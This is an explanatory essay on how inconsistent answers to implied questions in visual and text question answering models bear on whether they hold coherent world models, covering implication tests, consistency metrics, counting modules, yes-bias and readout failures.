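# What inconsistent answers to implied questions show about world models in question answering systems

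## What an implication test measures

A question answering model takes a question, often with a picture or a passage of text, and returns an answer. Researchers usually grade these models one question at a time. In *Are Red Roses Red?*, Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019) graded them on related questions instead. Their opening example is a photograph with one bird in it. The model correctly answered 1 to "How many birds?", but it answered yes to "Are there 2 birds?" and no to both "Is there 1 bird?" and "Are there any birds?" Together, these answers imply that the same picture contains zero, one and two birds.

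The "yes" makes the correct "1" hard to interpret. The model may have had no internal representation of the number of birds, and answered "1" only because it is a common answer to questions that begin "How many". Or it may have represented a single bird, and something went wrong between that representation and the "yes". To choose between such explanations, we have to know exactly what the test counts, and published tests of "consistency" count rather different things.

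### Implied questions

One item in a question answering test has three parts: a context c (the picture or passage), a question q and the correct answer a. An implication is a relation between two question-answer pairs about the same context. If a is the right answer to q, then a′ has to be the right answer to q′. Ribeiro and colleagues write it like this, with q′ as the implied question:

(c, q, a) → (c, q′, a′)

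They produced such pairs with a rule-based program. From "What room is this? Bathroom" it derived "Is this a bathroom? Yes", "Is there a bathroom in the picture? Yes" and "Is this a kitchen? No". To check that the first answer did imply the second, they showed crowd workers the first question and its answer, but not the picture, and asked the implied question. The workers answered 99% of the implied questions and got 97% of those right, but they answered only 13% of unrelated questions about the same pictures.

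An implication between two answers may hold in only one direction. If a horse is white, it is not brown, but a horse that is not brown could be black. Other answers imply each other. Answering "yes" to whether a pizza is vegetarian implies answering "no" to whether it has meat on it, and the reverse also holds. Both examples come from Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), who point out in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* that the relation is between the question-answer pairs and holds regardless of what a model answers.

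A paraphrase asks the same question in other words, so the answer stays the same, whereas an implied question is a different question whose answer follows from the original answer. Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019) made this distinction in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, for which they collected questions about a single visual fact that can have different answers. Some of these questions need common sense, such as knowing that a vegetarian pizza has no pepperoni on it. Researchers have not settled on terms for these tests. In *BECEL*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022) separate "semantic" consistency, which is making the same decision on texts with the same meaning, from "logical" consistency, but they classify the bird-style tests as semantic.

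A model can pass one test and fail the other. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, five versions of each of 350 logic questions. The model answered both the original and a passive-voice rewording correctly 98.7% of the time. The figure fell to 72.4% when the rewrite turned "if P then Q" into the equivalent "if not Q then not P".

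In the bird test, the photograph contains everything the model needs, but language models often receive a question with no context and have to answer from what they learned in training. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, gives the example that a model should not answer True to "This material is iron" and False to "This material is metal". Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, used claims such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". A model that answers from memory can't misread a picture, but it may never have learned that vertebrates have brains. In that case, the contradiction comes from the missing rule, and what the model has learned about vipers may be correct.

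### Consistency and accuracy

Accuracy is how often a model's answers are true. Consistency is how often they respect the implications between them. For a photograph with one bird, the combinations look like this:

| "How many birds?" | "Are there 2 birds?" | Do the answers fit together? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | none |
| 2 | yes | yes | two |
| 3 | no | yes | one |
| 1 | yes | no | one |
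| 3 | yes | no | two |

A pair of answers can be consistent and right, consistent and wrong, inconsistent with one error, or inconsistent with two. The row with "3" and "no" is easy to overlook because the answers are consistent even though the first is wrong and the second is right. A contradiction guarantees at least one error, since no photograph contains both exactly one bird and exactly two, but consistent answers may be right or wrong.

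Tascon-Morales and colleagues showed that consistency can rise while accuracy falls. They took the yes/no answers of LXMERT, a model for pictures and text, found the pairs that contradicted each other, and reversed the second answer in each. Consistency rose from 76.2% to 87.6%, but accuracy fell from 75.1% to 65.8%, because reversing the second answer removes the contradiction even when that answer was right.

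High accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. Jang and colleagues give a toy example with ten items, each in two versions that should receive the same answer. The model scores 80% on each version but misses a different two items each time, so it contradicts itself on four of the ten.

Many published scores combine accuracy and consistency. Gu and Chen count a question as consistent only if the model gets all five versions right. By that rule GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3%, though its accuracy on the original wording was 98.9%. Since it got nearly every original right, most of its failures contain a contradiction. But a weaker model could give wrong answers to all five versions that agree with each other, and they would still be counted as inconsistent.

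### When a score shows coupling

Coupling is the degree to which answers to different questions depend on the same internal representation. People usually hope to learn about coupling from a consistency test, but the usual score does not measure it. Ribeiro and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly and counted how often it also got the implied question right. The models they tested on picture questions averaged 75% or less. *GQA* (2019), a large set of picture questions, has a consistency score that uses the same principle.

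Suppose two models each answer a question q and an implied question q′ about 1,000 photographs. The numbers are invented.

| | q′ right, among 600 photographs where q was right | q′ right, among 400 where q was wrong | q′ right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 438 (73%) | 292 (73%) | 73% |
| Model B | 540 (90%) | 190 (47.5%) | 73% |

Model A is 73% consistent by the 2019 measure, but this isn't evidence of partial understanding, because it gets q′ right 73% of the time whether or not it got q right. Two separate programs that shared no information could produce the same results. Model B is as accurate as Model A on each question, but its accuracy on q′ differs by 42.5 percentage points depending on whether it got q right. Only that difference can show whether a model's answers to the two questions are linked. Tascon-Morales and colleagues instead measure consistency as the share of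 all implications that are not broken, including those where the first answer was wrong, and Model A would score 84% on their formula.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, met the same problem when they compared the errors of people and neural networks on the same images. Two accurate observers agree on many images by chance alone. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be

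p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The same arithmetic applies to two questions put to one model. With accuracies of 60% and 73%, the expected share is 54.6%. Model A's observed share is exactly that, and Model B's is 75%. Geirhos and colleagues subtract the expected share from the observed one and divide the result by the largest possible difference, which gives a statistic known as Cohen's kappa. Model A scores 0 and Model B about 0.45.

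*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the corrected statistic is undefined when both accuracies are perfect and zero when exactly one is. If a model never miscounts birds, the column for wrong answers is empty, so perfect consistency shows that the model is accurate but not how its answers are coupled.

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, paired questions such as "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" with simpler ones such as "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" and reported every combination for a model called Pythia. It got both right in 50.05% of cases, only the main question in 19.73%, only the simpler one in 17.40% and neither in 12.83%. So it answered the simpler question correctly 71.7% of the time after a right main answer and 57.6% after a wrong one. The 14-point gap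 gives a much more modest impression than the 71.7% does. (These pairs are not strict implications in this direction. Yellow skin is enough to call a banana ripe, but black spots might be too.)

Hase and colleagues found a wider gap in small language models answering from memory. The models got the implied claim right 85.6% of the time when they had judged the premise correctly, and 58.3% when they had not. They did badly in the other direction, rejecting the premise only 16.5% of the time when their answer to the implied claim ruled it out.

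Even a wide gap is only limited evidence that a model's answers are coupled, because a clear photograph makes both questions easier, and that alone will make correct answers occur together. The gap can also understate coupling, since a thoroughly coupled model that registers three birds where there is one will still answer "Are there any birds?" correctly.

A more direct check is to measure how often the second answer matches the model's own first answer, right or wrong, and compare that rate with chance. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports such a check on objects made of coloured blocks. Twelve current models gave the number of blocks of each colour and, separately, named the most common colours. The two answers matched on 21.6% of objects, compared with 2.4% expected by chance. The models' answers about the total number of blocks matched the sum of their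 own colour counts no more often than chance. Apparently a model's answers can be weakly related for one pair of questions and unrelated for another, so a single consistency figure for a model may hide large differences between pairs.

### What might lie behind a contradiction

Answers can be coupled only if they share something. A world model here means an internal representation of a situation or of facts that many answers draw on, so that changing it changes them all. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make part of this definition precise in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They split the network's computation into two steps, one that turns the input into an internal state and one that turns that state into an output. The state contains a world model if some simple function maps it to a simplified description of the situation, such as the number of birds.

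Researchers look for that function with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to test what information they contain. The probe has to be simple, or it might compute the number of birds itself. Li and colleagues add that the same kind of simple function must fail on the raw input; otherwise the network has contributed nothing. They also do not infer a world model from good answers, because a long enough lookup table could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe, and few people would call that table a model of the game.

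The second step in their scheme is the readout, the part of the computation that turns internal representations into an answer. In older models this is a classifier layer. In language models it is the last layers together with the answer format set by the prompt. Information can be present in the representations without reaching the answer. In the coloured-block study, a probe on the image data that reached the language part of one model recovered the exact count of every colour for 65.0% of objects, while the model's own answers were exactly right for 3.0%. A count that only a probe can find is not yet a world model in the sense used here, because the model's answers do not use it.

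A model may answer well without representing what a question is about if it relies on a surface correlation, a regularity between the wording of questions and their usual answers. Ribeiro and colleagues note that in one popular set of picture questions, answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a ..." is correct 87% of the time.

Using these terms, we can interpret the bird contradiction in three ways. All three fit the four answers, so we have to judge each by what else it predicts.

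One possible reading is that the model has learned surface correlations and has no coherent picture of the scene. Ribeiro and colleagues seem to favor this reading, writing that such models "do not really understand the context or the questions". If they are right, the "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" should depend on the wording, and the model should usually give the same answer when shown a different photograph. A probe should find no bird count in the model that both answers depend on.

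Another explanation is that the model represents the scene coherently, with one bird in it, but its readout connects some questions poorly to that representation. Selvaraju and colleagues allow for this when they remark that a model might register a yellow banana and still fail to link it to the word "yellow". If so, a probe should recover "one bird" even while the model answers that there are two. Changing the answer format or retraining only the readout should remove the contradiction.

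The model may instead hold many partial pictures, with the form of a question determining which of them the answer draws on. Answers should then be consistent within a family of questions, such as those that ask for a number, and contradictions should appear between families. Altering the representation behind "How many birds?" should change the other counting answers too, but leave the "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" unchanged.

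## The case that inconsistent answers come from surface correlations

When Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests in 2019, researchers already knew that a model could score well without understanding much. In VQA, a set of questions about photographs, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is". In SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text, a model can often succeed by picking a phrase of the right type, such as a date, that appears near words from the question. Test designers had responded by adding pictures and questions that break these patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that a more basic problem remained, because a model graded on one question at a time can still use a different trick for each answer.

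*Are Red Roses Red?* argues that if a model answers "1" to "How many birds?" because it has registered one bird, it should also answer "no" to "Are there 2 birds?" If it answers "yes", the "1" probably came from something other than registering one bird. From the models' scores on implied questions, the paper concludes that they lacked "real comprehension of the concepts behind many of their correct predictions".

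### Making and checking the implied questions

The argument works only if the second answer follows from the first. Ribeiro and colleagues used a program that parsed each question and answer and produced new questions of seven types. The new questions about photographs all have yes/no answers. In SQuAD, an answer must be a phrase from the passage, so the program instead turned the question and answer into a statement and asked about a different part of it.

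| Type | Share of questions covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical equivalence (pictures) | 56.8% | "Who painted the wall? Man" gives "Did the man paint the wall? Yes" |
| Necessary condition (pictures) | 50.2% | "How many birds? 1" gives "Are there any birds? Yes" |
| Mutual exclusion (pictures) | 34.6% | "How many birds? 1" gives "Are there 2 birds? No" |
| Subject (text) | 29.3% | "When did Zhenjin die? 1285" gives "Who died in 1285? Zhenjin" |
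| Direct object (text) | 10.0% | "When did Denmark join the EU? 1972" gives "What did Denmark join in 1972? The EU" |
| Modifier (text) | 29.7% | "When did the Chinese famine begin? 1331" gives "Which famine began in 1331? Chinese" |
| Preposition (text) | 46.1% | "Who received a bid in 1915? Edison" gives "When did Edison receive a bid? 1915" |

Mutual exclusion required answers that could not be true if the original answer was. The program added one to a number, or looked up opposites and sibling terms (kitchen for bathroom) in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning.

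Crowd workers could draw nearly all the picture inferences from the original question and answer alone. They did almost as well with text, where they answered 95% of 100 implied questions and got 97% of those right, but answered only 4% of unrelated questions about the same passages. People can therefore draw these inferences easily, but some model failures may not be failures of inference, because some of the questions the program generated are odd. One randomly chosen example is "Is the area on the top of the clock tower?", where the expected answer is "no" because the original answer was a cross. But other workers rated the generated questions almost as natural as the originals, so bad phrasing can't account for much of the inconsistency.

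### The scores and the explanation from training data

The three picture models were SAAA, a simple baseline; a model with a built-in counting module; and BAN, which combines the picture and question in a more elaborate way.

| Model | Accuracy | Logical equivalence | Necessary condition | Mutual exclusion | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 61.5% | 76.6% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 72.7% |
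| Counting model | 65.2% | 81.2% | 92.0% | 42.8% | 75.0% |
| BAN | 64.5% | 73.1% | 87.3% | 50.4% | 72.5% |

The worst results came from questions that added one to a correct count, like "Are there 2 birds?" for a photograph with one. SAAA answered 35.3% of these correctly, the counting model 22.4% and BAN 32.2%, all below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no at random.

Ribeiro and colleagues trace this to the training data. Numbers occur in 12.3% of the answers in VQA but in only 0.3% of the questions, so a model gets much practice at producing "2" as an answer and almost none at interpreting it in a question. The four text models averaged between 70.9% and 72.9% consistency, and did worst on direct-object questions (65.9% to 69.3%). Their training questions show a similar imbalance. The question word belongs to the direct object, as in "Who did Hayk defeat?", about 12% of the time,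 and to the subject 53% of the time.

These models' accuracy depended on whether a number appeared in the question or in the answer, and they did badly on the forms that were rare in training. This is good evidence for the surface-correlation view, which predicts where the errors will fall. The form of the question should matter much less to a model that first works out what the picture or passage contains and then answers from that. The evidence is only correlational, though, and even a model with a correct count might need training to use it in an unfamiliar kind of question.

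### How much a habit of answering "yes" explains

A tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the picture could explain the pattern across the three types of picture implication. The appendix to the 2019 paper lists 21 randomly selected implications for pictures. The answer is "yes" for all 16 logical-equivalence and necessary-condition questions and "no" for all five mutual-exclusion questions. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore get the 16 right and the five wrong.

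We can estimate how such a program would do on the whole test by weighting each type by its coverage:

(56.8 + 50.2) / (56.8 + 50.2 + 34.6) = 75.6%.

The same weights reproduce the models' published averages to within a percentage point, so the comparison seems fair. None of the three models beat 75.6%. If the printed examples are typical, we can't use the headline average to distinguish a model with partial understanding from a program that prints one word.

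The models leaned towards "yes", but they answered it more often when it was correct, so they were not such programs. If every wrong answer to a yes/no question was the opposite word, SAAA answered "yes" to 76.6% of the equivalence questions, where "yes" was right, and to 57.7% of the mutual-exclusion questions, where it was wrong. The difference is 19 percentage points for SAAA and about 24 for each of the other two models.

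Those 19 to 24 points might come from looking at the picture, but they might also come from the wording, because the program's false alternatives are often less likely than the truth. In one of the printed pairs, the questions are whether a couch is blue and whether it is orange, and a model that had never seen the photograph could reasonably choose blue.

*GQA*, the other large test of 2019, includes as a control a model trained on questions alone, without pictures, and scores its consistency in the same way as that of the other models. This model scored 68.7%, the best model with pictures scored 81.6%, and people scored 98.4%. *GQA* predicted that consistency would be harder to reach by educated guessing than accuracy, but the model without pictures answered only 41.1% of all questions correctly, well below its consistency score. Many of the implied questions have just two possible answers,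 which makes guessing easier. Pictures added about 13 points of consistency, though this comparison is rough because the two models answered different sets of original questions correctly.

The yes-habit gives the surface-correlation view only mixed support. It is a very crude surface correlation, so finding it confirms that the form of a question influences the answer. But it also makes the contradiction weaker evidence of how the model reached its earlier correct answer. If a model tends to say "yes" to anything, its "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" carries almost no information about how it arrived at "1", which it might have done by counting properly.

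The habit of answering "yes" also can't explain the bird example. The model answered "no" to both "Is there 1 bird?" and "Are there any birds?", but the habit would have led it to answer both correctly.

### The model that had a counter

The model in the bird example, which was the one with the counting module, scored lowest on the questions that added one to the count, such as "Are there 2 birds?" Ribeiro and colleagues remark on this result, which seems to support their case strongly because the model was built to count. What the result means depends on how the count reaches the answer.

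Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2018), in *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*, designed their counting module because models of that period could lose the number of objects before choosing an answer. Those models weighted each object in a picture by its relevance to the question, scaled the weights to sum to 1, and used them to average the objects' features. One cat gets a weight of 1 and two identical cats get 0.5 each, so the average is the same in both cases.

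The module takes the weights before this scaling, along with the boxes an object detector has drawn. It merges overlapping boxes, since they probably show the same object, and estimates how many objects remain. It outputs a list of eleven values, one for each number from 0 to 10. With one clearly visible bird, the value for 1 is high and the others are zero. The model transforms this list and adds it to the classifier's hidden layer, which already combines picture and question features. A rescaling step and a final linear layer then produce a score for each of 3,000 possible answers, including "yes", "no", "1" and "2".

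Because the count joins by addition, and only linear steps follow, its effect on the final scores is also an addition. Take the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", so that a positive margin means "yes":

margin = f(picture features, question) + g(count).

The function g is the same whatever number the question mentions. Suppose we want correct answers to "Is there 1 bird?" and "Are there 2 birds?" for two photographs, one with a single bird and one with a pair. Let f₁ and f₂ be the respective contributions of these questions, and assume that the rest of the network carries no information about quantity.

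- "Is there 1 bird?" requires f₁ + g(1) > 0 and f₁ + g(2) < 0, so g(1) must be larger than g(2).
- "Are there 2 birds?" requires f₂ + g(1) < 0 and f₂ + g(2) > 0, so g(2) must be larger than g(1).

The main path from the counter to the answer can only raise or lower "yes" whatever number the question contains, so no amount of training would let this classifier compare the module's count with that number through this path alone. Some information could leak through elsewhere. The object detector learned separate labels for "tree" and "trees", so its features contain a crude signal of quantity, and the question influences the weights from which the module counts.

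This may explain why the counting model did worst. Questions like "Are there any birds?" train the classifier to treat a higher count as making "yes" more likely. That would also make it more likely to answer "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" when there is one. The counting model also had the highest score on necessary conditions, at 92.0%, which fits this guess, though its "no" to "Are there any birds?" in the opening example goes against it.

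On the surface-correlation view, the model can answer "1" correctly without any concept of one, because training only linked one pattern of the module's values to the word "1" after "How many". Someone who blames the readout would cite the same wiring as strong evidence that the model contains a count, in a known place, that its classifier can't apply to the question. If the model instead holds partial pictures, the count belongs to the picture used for number questions, while yes/no questions rely mostly on the averaged features. An experimenter could separate these accounts by overwriting the module's output with "2" and recording which answers changed.

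The module did not always count well, either. According to Zhang and colleagues, it raised accuracy on "How many" questions from 51.7% to 57.0%. They also tested the model on pairs of photographs for which the same question has different answers. It got both right 26.6% of the time, up from 20.0% without the module. Evidently, much of the counting in these models depended more on the question than on the photograph, with or without the module.

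If a model contradicts itself about the number of birds, we can't conclude from that alone that it has no count of them. In this case, the way the model's parts are connected could cause the contradiction even if the count were perfect.

### Training on implications

If models contradict themselves because they weren't trained on implied questions, training on such questions should remove the contradictions. Ribeiro and colleagues used a program to generate implications, added one to the training data for each question that had one, retrained the models, and tested them on new implications from the same program. They also collected implications written by crowd workers, 3,277 for pictures and 1,027 for text.

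| Picture model | Program's implications, before | After | Workers' implications, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 72.7% | 94.4% | 73.0% | 75.6% |
| Counting model | 75.0% | 94.1% | 73.8% | 77.3% |
| BAN | 72.4% | 95.0% | 72.3% | 77.9% |

Retraining removed about 80% of the errors on program-generated questions, but only 10% to 20% of the errors on human-written ones. The text models improved less on both. Their scores rose from 71–73% to 79–82% on the program-generated questions, and by zero to about five percentage points on the human-written ones.

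A model that had learned a rule, such as that a thing of one color is not also another color, should apply it no matter who phrases the question. These models apparently learned the program's phrasing. They started with nearly the same score on both sets, so the workers' questions were not harder to begin with. The workers' questions did include things the program never produced, such as negations, comparisons with "more" and "less", and "one" written as a word. Some also required outside knowledge, like the fact that a double-decker bus has two levels. A model could know the rule and still miss those questions, so the shortfall somewhat overstates how much the models lack the rule. But negations and spelled-out numbers don't require outside knowledge.

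The wording of the program's questions may also have revealed their answers. Another of its printed examples is "Is this an unchristian home?", with the answer "no". Hardly anyone would ask that about a photograph unprompted, so a model could learn to answer "no" to questions with strange words and become more consistent without using the picture. Accuracy on the original questions also stayed within a percentage point of its earlier level for all three picture models, although a better grasp of what the photographs contained should have improved it.

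One feature of the method limits what we can conclude. The models saw each implication as a separate training question. Nothing in the training told them that two answers belonged together, or penalized a contradiction as such. The experiment therefore shows that practice with one family of questions transfers poorly to another, and it leaves open whether a model could learn to respect its own answers if the training asked for that. (Language models have a related problem with facts that they learned in one direction only, known as the reversal curse.)

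Ray and colleagues found the same split with different data. They grouped questions about a single visual fact and counted a group as consistent only if the model answered every question in it correctly. An existing model was consistent on 36.3% of the groups that a program generated by simple logic, and on 26.1% of those that people wrote using common sense. Further training on both kinds raised the first figure to 54.7% but lowered the second slightly, to 24.7%. They also tried a more selective method, in which a second network generated implied questions during training and a third checked the answers for agreement. The best result on the human-written groups was 27.5%. They do not report how consistently people answer these questions, so we can't tell how much the models could have improved.

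### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

The models of 2019 chose from a fixed list of answers and were trained on one collection of questions. Current vision-language models join an image encoder to a large language model trained on far more text, which certainly included questions with numbers in them. The explanation based on the 0.3% figure therefore no longer applies, and the old scores are out of date. But current models still contradict themselves, and some researchers still attribute this to surface correlations.

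Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, describe a model that answers "yes" when asked whether a batter has hit the ball, then says that the ball is flying towards the batter. They take such cases to suggest that models "exploit spurious correlations". Their test uses pairs of questions whose answers imply each other, given the picture, on topics including mirrors, motives and clock faces. They call a pair consistent if the model gets both questions right or both wrong. The last column below gives the consistency rate that independent errors would produce, calculated with the formula in the previous section and assuming that the two questions are equally hard.

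| Model | Both right | Both right or both wrong | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.0% | 76.8% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.1% | 71.2% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.8% | 53.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.2% | 41.9% | 53.0% |

The large models' scores are similar to those from 2019, but the questions are much harder, so the models may still have improved. The last column shows that most of the consistency of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is what we would expect from accurate models whose two answers were independent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less accurate than either, but its two answers are more strongly associated. The smallest model falls below the expected rate, so it was more likely to get one question wrong when it got the other right. A fixed preference for one answer has this effect whenever the two correct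 answers differ.

Opposite questions are a cleaner test of such preferences, because a model that always says "yes", or always "no", must fail. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports results for pairs like "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?", asked about classic visual illusions and altered versions of them. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions in 46.8% of cases. The Claude models gave opposite answers 86% to 89% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 88% of the time. These larger models mostly don't repeat the same answer regardless of the question, at least on questions of this kind.

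Consistent answers can also come from surface correlations. About 27% to 30% of all pairs from the Claude models, and 28% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, were consistent and wrong. A model that recognized a famous illusion and repeated the textbook answer would produce such pairs when the researchers had altered the picture. If one well-learned association is strong enough to determine both answers, they will agree but depend little on the picture.

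Smaller and older models still have a strong tendency to answer "yes". *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 agreed with absurd statements about pictures 78% of the time, and Qwen-VL-chat 75%. Training can change this tendency. In *VaPR* (2025), LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL all favored "yes" on a set of paired questions, but said "no" more often than "yes" after training on preferences between better and worse answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some text-only language models lean heavily towards "yes" and others towards "no", and that this still holds for recent reasoning models.

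An experiment on LLaVA-1.5 suggests that a habit of answering "yes" can hide information the model has. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, found that the model answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on three tests where about half the right answers are "yes". Its input consists of a fixed opening text, a picture and a question. In the last eight of its 32 layers, much of the model's attention (the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes) went to the opening text. Chan and colleagues moved that attention to the picture and the question, without retraining the model. It then answered "yes" less often on all six of their tests. On one of them, which asks about captions that differ only in word order, it got both questions of a pair right more than twice as often as before. Deleting the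 attention without moving it hardly helped. The model therefore already had the information to distinguish some of these cases, so its "yes" answers were poor evidence that it lacked that information.

Researchers have also returned to training for consistency, this time by rewarding agreement. Jing and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write pairs of equivalent questions about 5,000 photographs, and rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-3B for correct answers and for answers that agreed. On their own test, the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 33.2% to 64.4%. With the reward for agreement alone, the share still reached 61.7%. Unlike the retraining of 2019, this training also improved results on other material. Accuracy on V*Bench, a test of finding details in pictures, rose from 64.4% to 80.2%.

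Most of the gain on V*Bench did not depend on the equivalent questions. When Jing and colleagues replaced their question pairs with 5,000 random examples from another training set, V*Bench accuracy still reached 75.4%, which preserved roughly 11 of the 16 points gained. On their own test, the same replacement lowered the share of pairs with both answers right to 41.7%. The equivalent questions helped most on a test full of similar questions, much as in 2019.

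The coloured-block study, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, gives a plain example of a surface correlation. With the pictures removed, three models answered "3" every time they were asked how many floors of an object were visible, and were right 43% of the time. Models that saw the pictures also had trouble. GPT-5 named the most common colours correctly for 24% of objects and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 35%, compared with 77% for people. On the complete count of every colour, GPT-5 scored 3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% and people 93%.

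The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 800 examples of the counting task, and its score for complete counts rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. A correct set of counts determines which colours are most common. Yet the trained model answered that question correctly for only 35.0% of objects when it worked from the pictures, compared with 74.2% when it received its own counts as text.

The gap was even wider for the objects that the model had counted perfectly. It named the most common colour correctly 99.4% of the time from the written counts and 40.8% of the time from the pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues supposed that their models had never learned to reason about a number in a question. This model, by contrast, can produce the counts and can work out the most common colour from them almost without error, but it doesn't combine the two steps when it is given only the picture.

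## The case that the answers are poorly connected to what the model represents

If the researchers in the coloured-block study had asked their trained model only for the most common colour, it would have seemed unable to count. On the weak-coupling reading, many contradictions are misleading in the same way. A contradiction shows that the processes behind two answers differ somewhere, but they may differ only after the model has represented the scene correctly.

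### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behavior meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard "under ideal conditions". A student who cheats on a test performs well without competence, and a student who panics performs badly despite having it. They complain that researchers often suspect language models of performing well without competence, but seldom consider that the models might be competent and still perform badly.

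*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that we can infer from a model's failure at a task that it lacks the relevant capacity only if no equally good explanation is compatible with its having that capacity. Millière and Rathkopf list several such explanations: the test may demand an unrelated skill, the model may have too little computation available before it must answer, or another mechanism may interfere. As an example of interference, they cite a small network that had learned a general method for clock arithmetic but still got new problems wrong, because answers it had memorized disrupted the method until further training removed them.

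The phrase "under ideal conditions" is a weak point because it could excuse any failure. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard, requiring a competent model to answer a whole family of problems correctly in every equivalent wording. Their problems describe people standing in a line, using statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" or the equivalent "Bob is behind Amy", and ask who is at each end. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original versions right, but it got both the original and the reworded version right for only 56.8% of the pairs. It therefore fails their standard, though they add that such pairs of answers can't show where in the model the failure occurs.

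Another of their results helps the weak-coupling side. On lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 was right on both versions or wrong on both 79.2% of the time when it answered immediately, and 99.4% of the time when it reasoned at length first. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so most of the inconsistency in its immediate answers came from having too little computation. (With 2,048 people and a different mix of wordings, the figure fell to 67% even with long reasoning.)

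The claim that answers are poorly connected to what the model represents merely explains away inconsistencies unless its proponents can identify where the connection fails and show that a change there improves the answers. The main candidates are the output layer, the answer format and the retrieval of stored information.

### Where the connection can fail

A language model's last step turns its final hidden state, a list of numbers h, into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Each word v has its own list of weights w_v, and its score is the product h · w_v. Training has to produce both a useful h and suitable weights, and *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the weights can lag behind. The paper studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early copy of Pythia-1B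 scored "is" above "are". Replacing its output weights with those from the end of training reversed the order, even though the hidden state was the same. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, a probe distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly at a stage when the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

This lag mostly disappears early in training, so it can't explain why finished models contradict themselves. But finished models can lose information near the output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tests Qwen and LLaMA models on counting the characters in a word. It reports that a probe finds the right count inside the models, but their last layers make that count less likely as the answer. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) describes five models for sound and video in which the correct answer is readable midway through the network but fades before the output.

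Earlier layers can also be further from the truth than the output. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) studied short questions where a single word, such as a negation, reverses the answer, and found that the middle layers leaned towards the wrong answer and the last layers corrected it. If we took the middle layers as the model's real view, we would conclude that these models were wrong about questions they answered correctly.

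The answer format can matter even when the output layer works well. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested the same kind of grammatical knowledge in two ways. For example, one method compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet", while the other quotes the phrase and asks the model which word is most likely to come next. The direct comparison generally gave similar or better results, and the two methods agreed less as the prompt became less like ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

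Their models were small by current standards, but format still affects newer ones. *DelegationBench* (2026) put 48 questions about whether an AI agent should act or ask first into five equivalent formats. Across formats, the share of questions on which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven models answered questions about six medical cases both as multiple choice and in their own words. Whether a model passed depended on the format in 16 of 42 comparisons. Ten of these favored the free answer and six favored multiple choice, so neither format consistently brought out more of what the models knew.

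Deng found that Llama-3-8B got 54% of a set of everyday scenarios right when it wrote its answer freely, and 85% when Deng compared the probabilities it gave to the full text of each option. Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 69% to 72%. Some of the improvement probably comes from the scoring, which measures how the model's preference shifts between two versions of a scenario and so cancels any constant preference for one option. A model that always chose the same option could still get credit if its preference shifted in the right direction.

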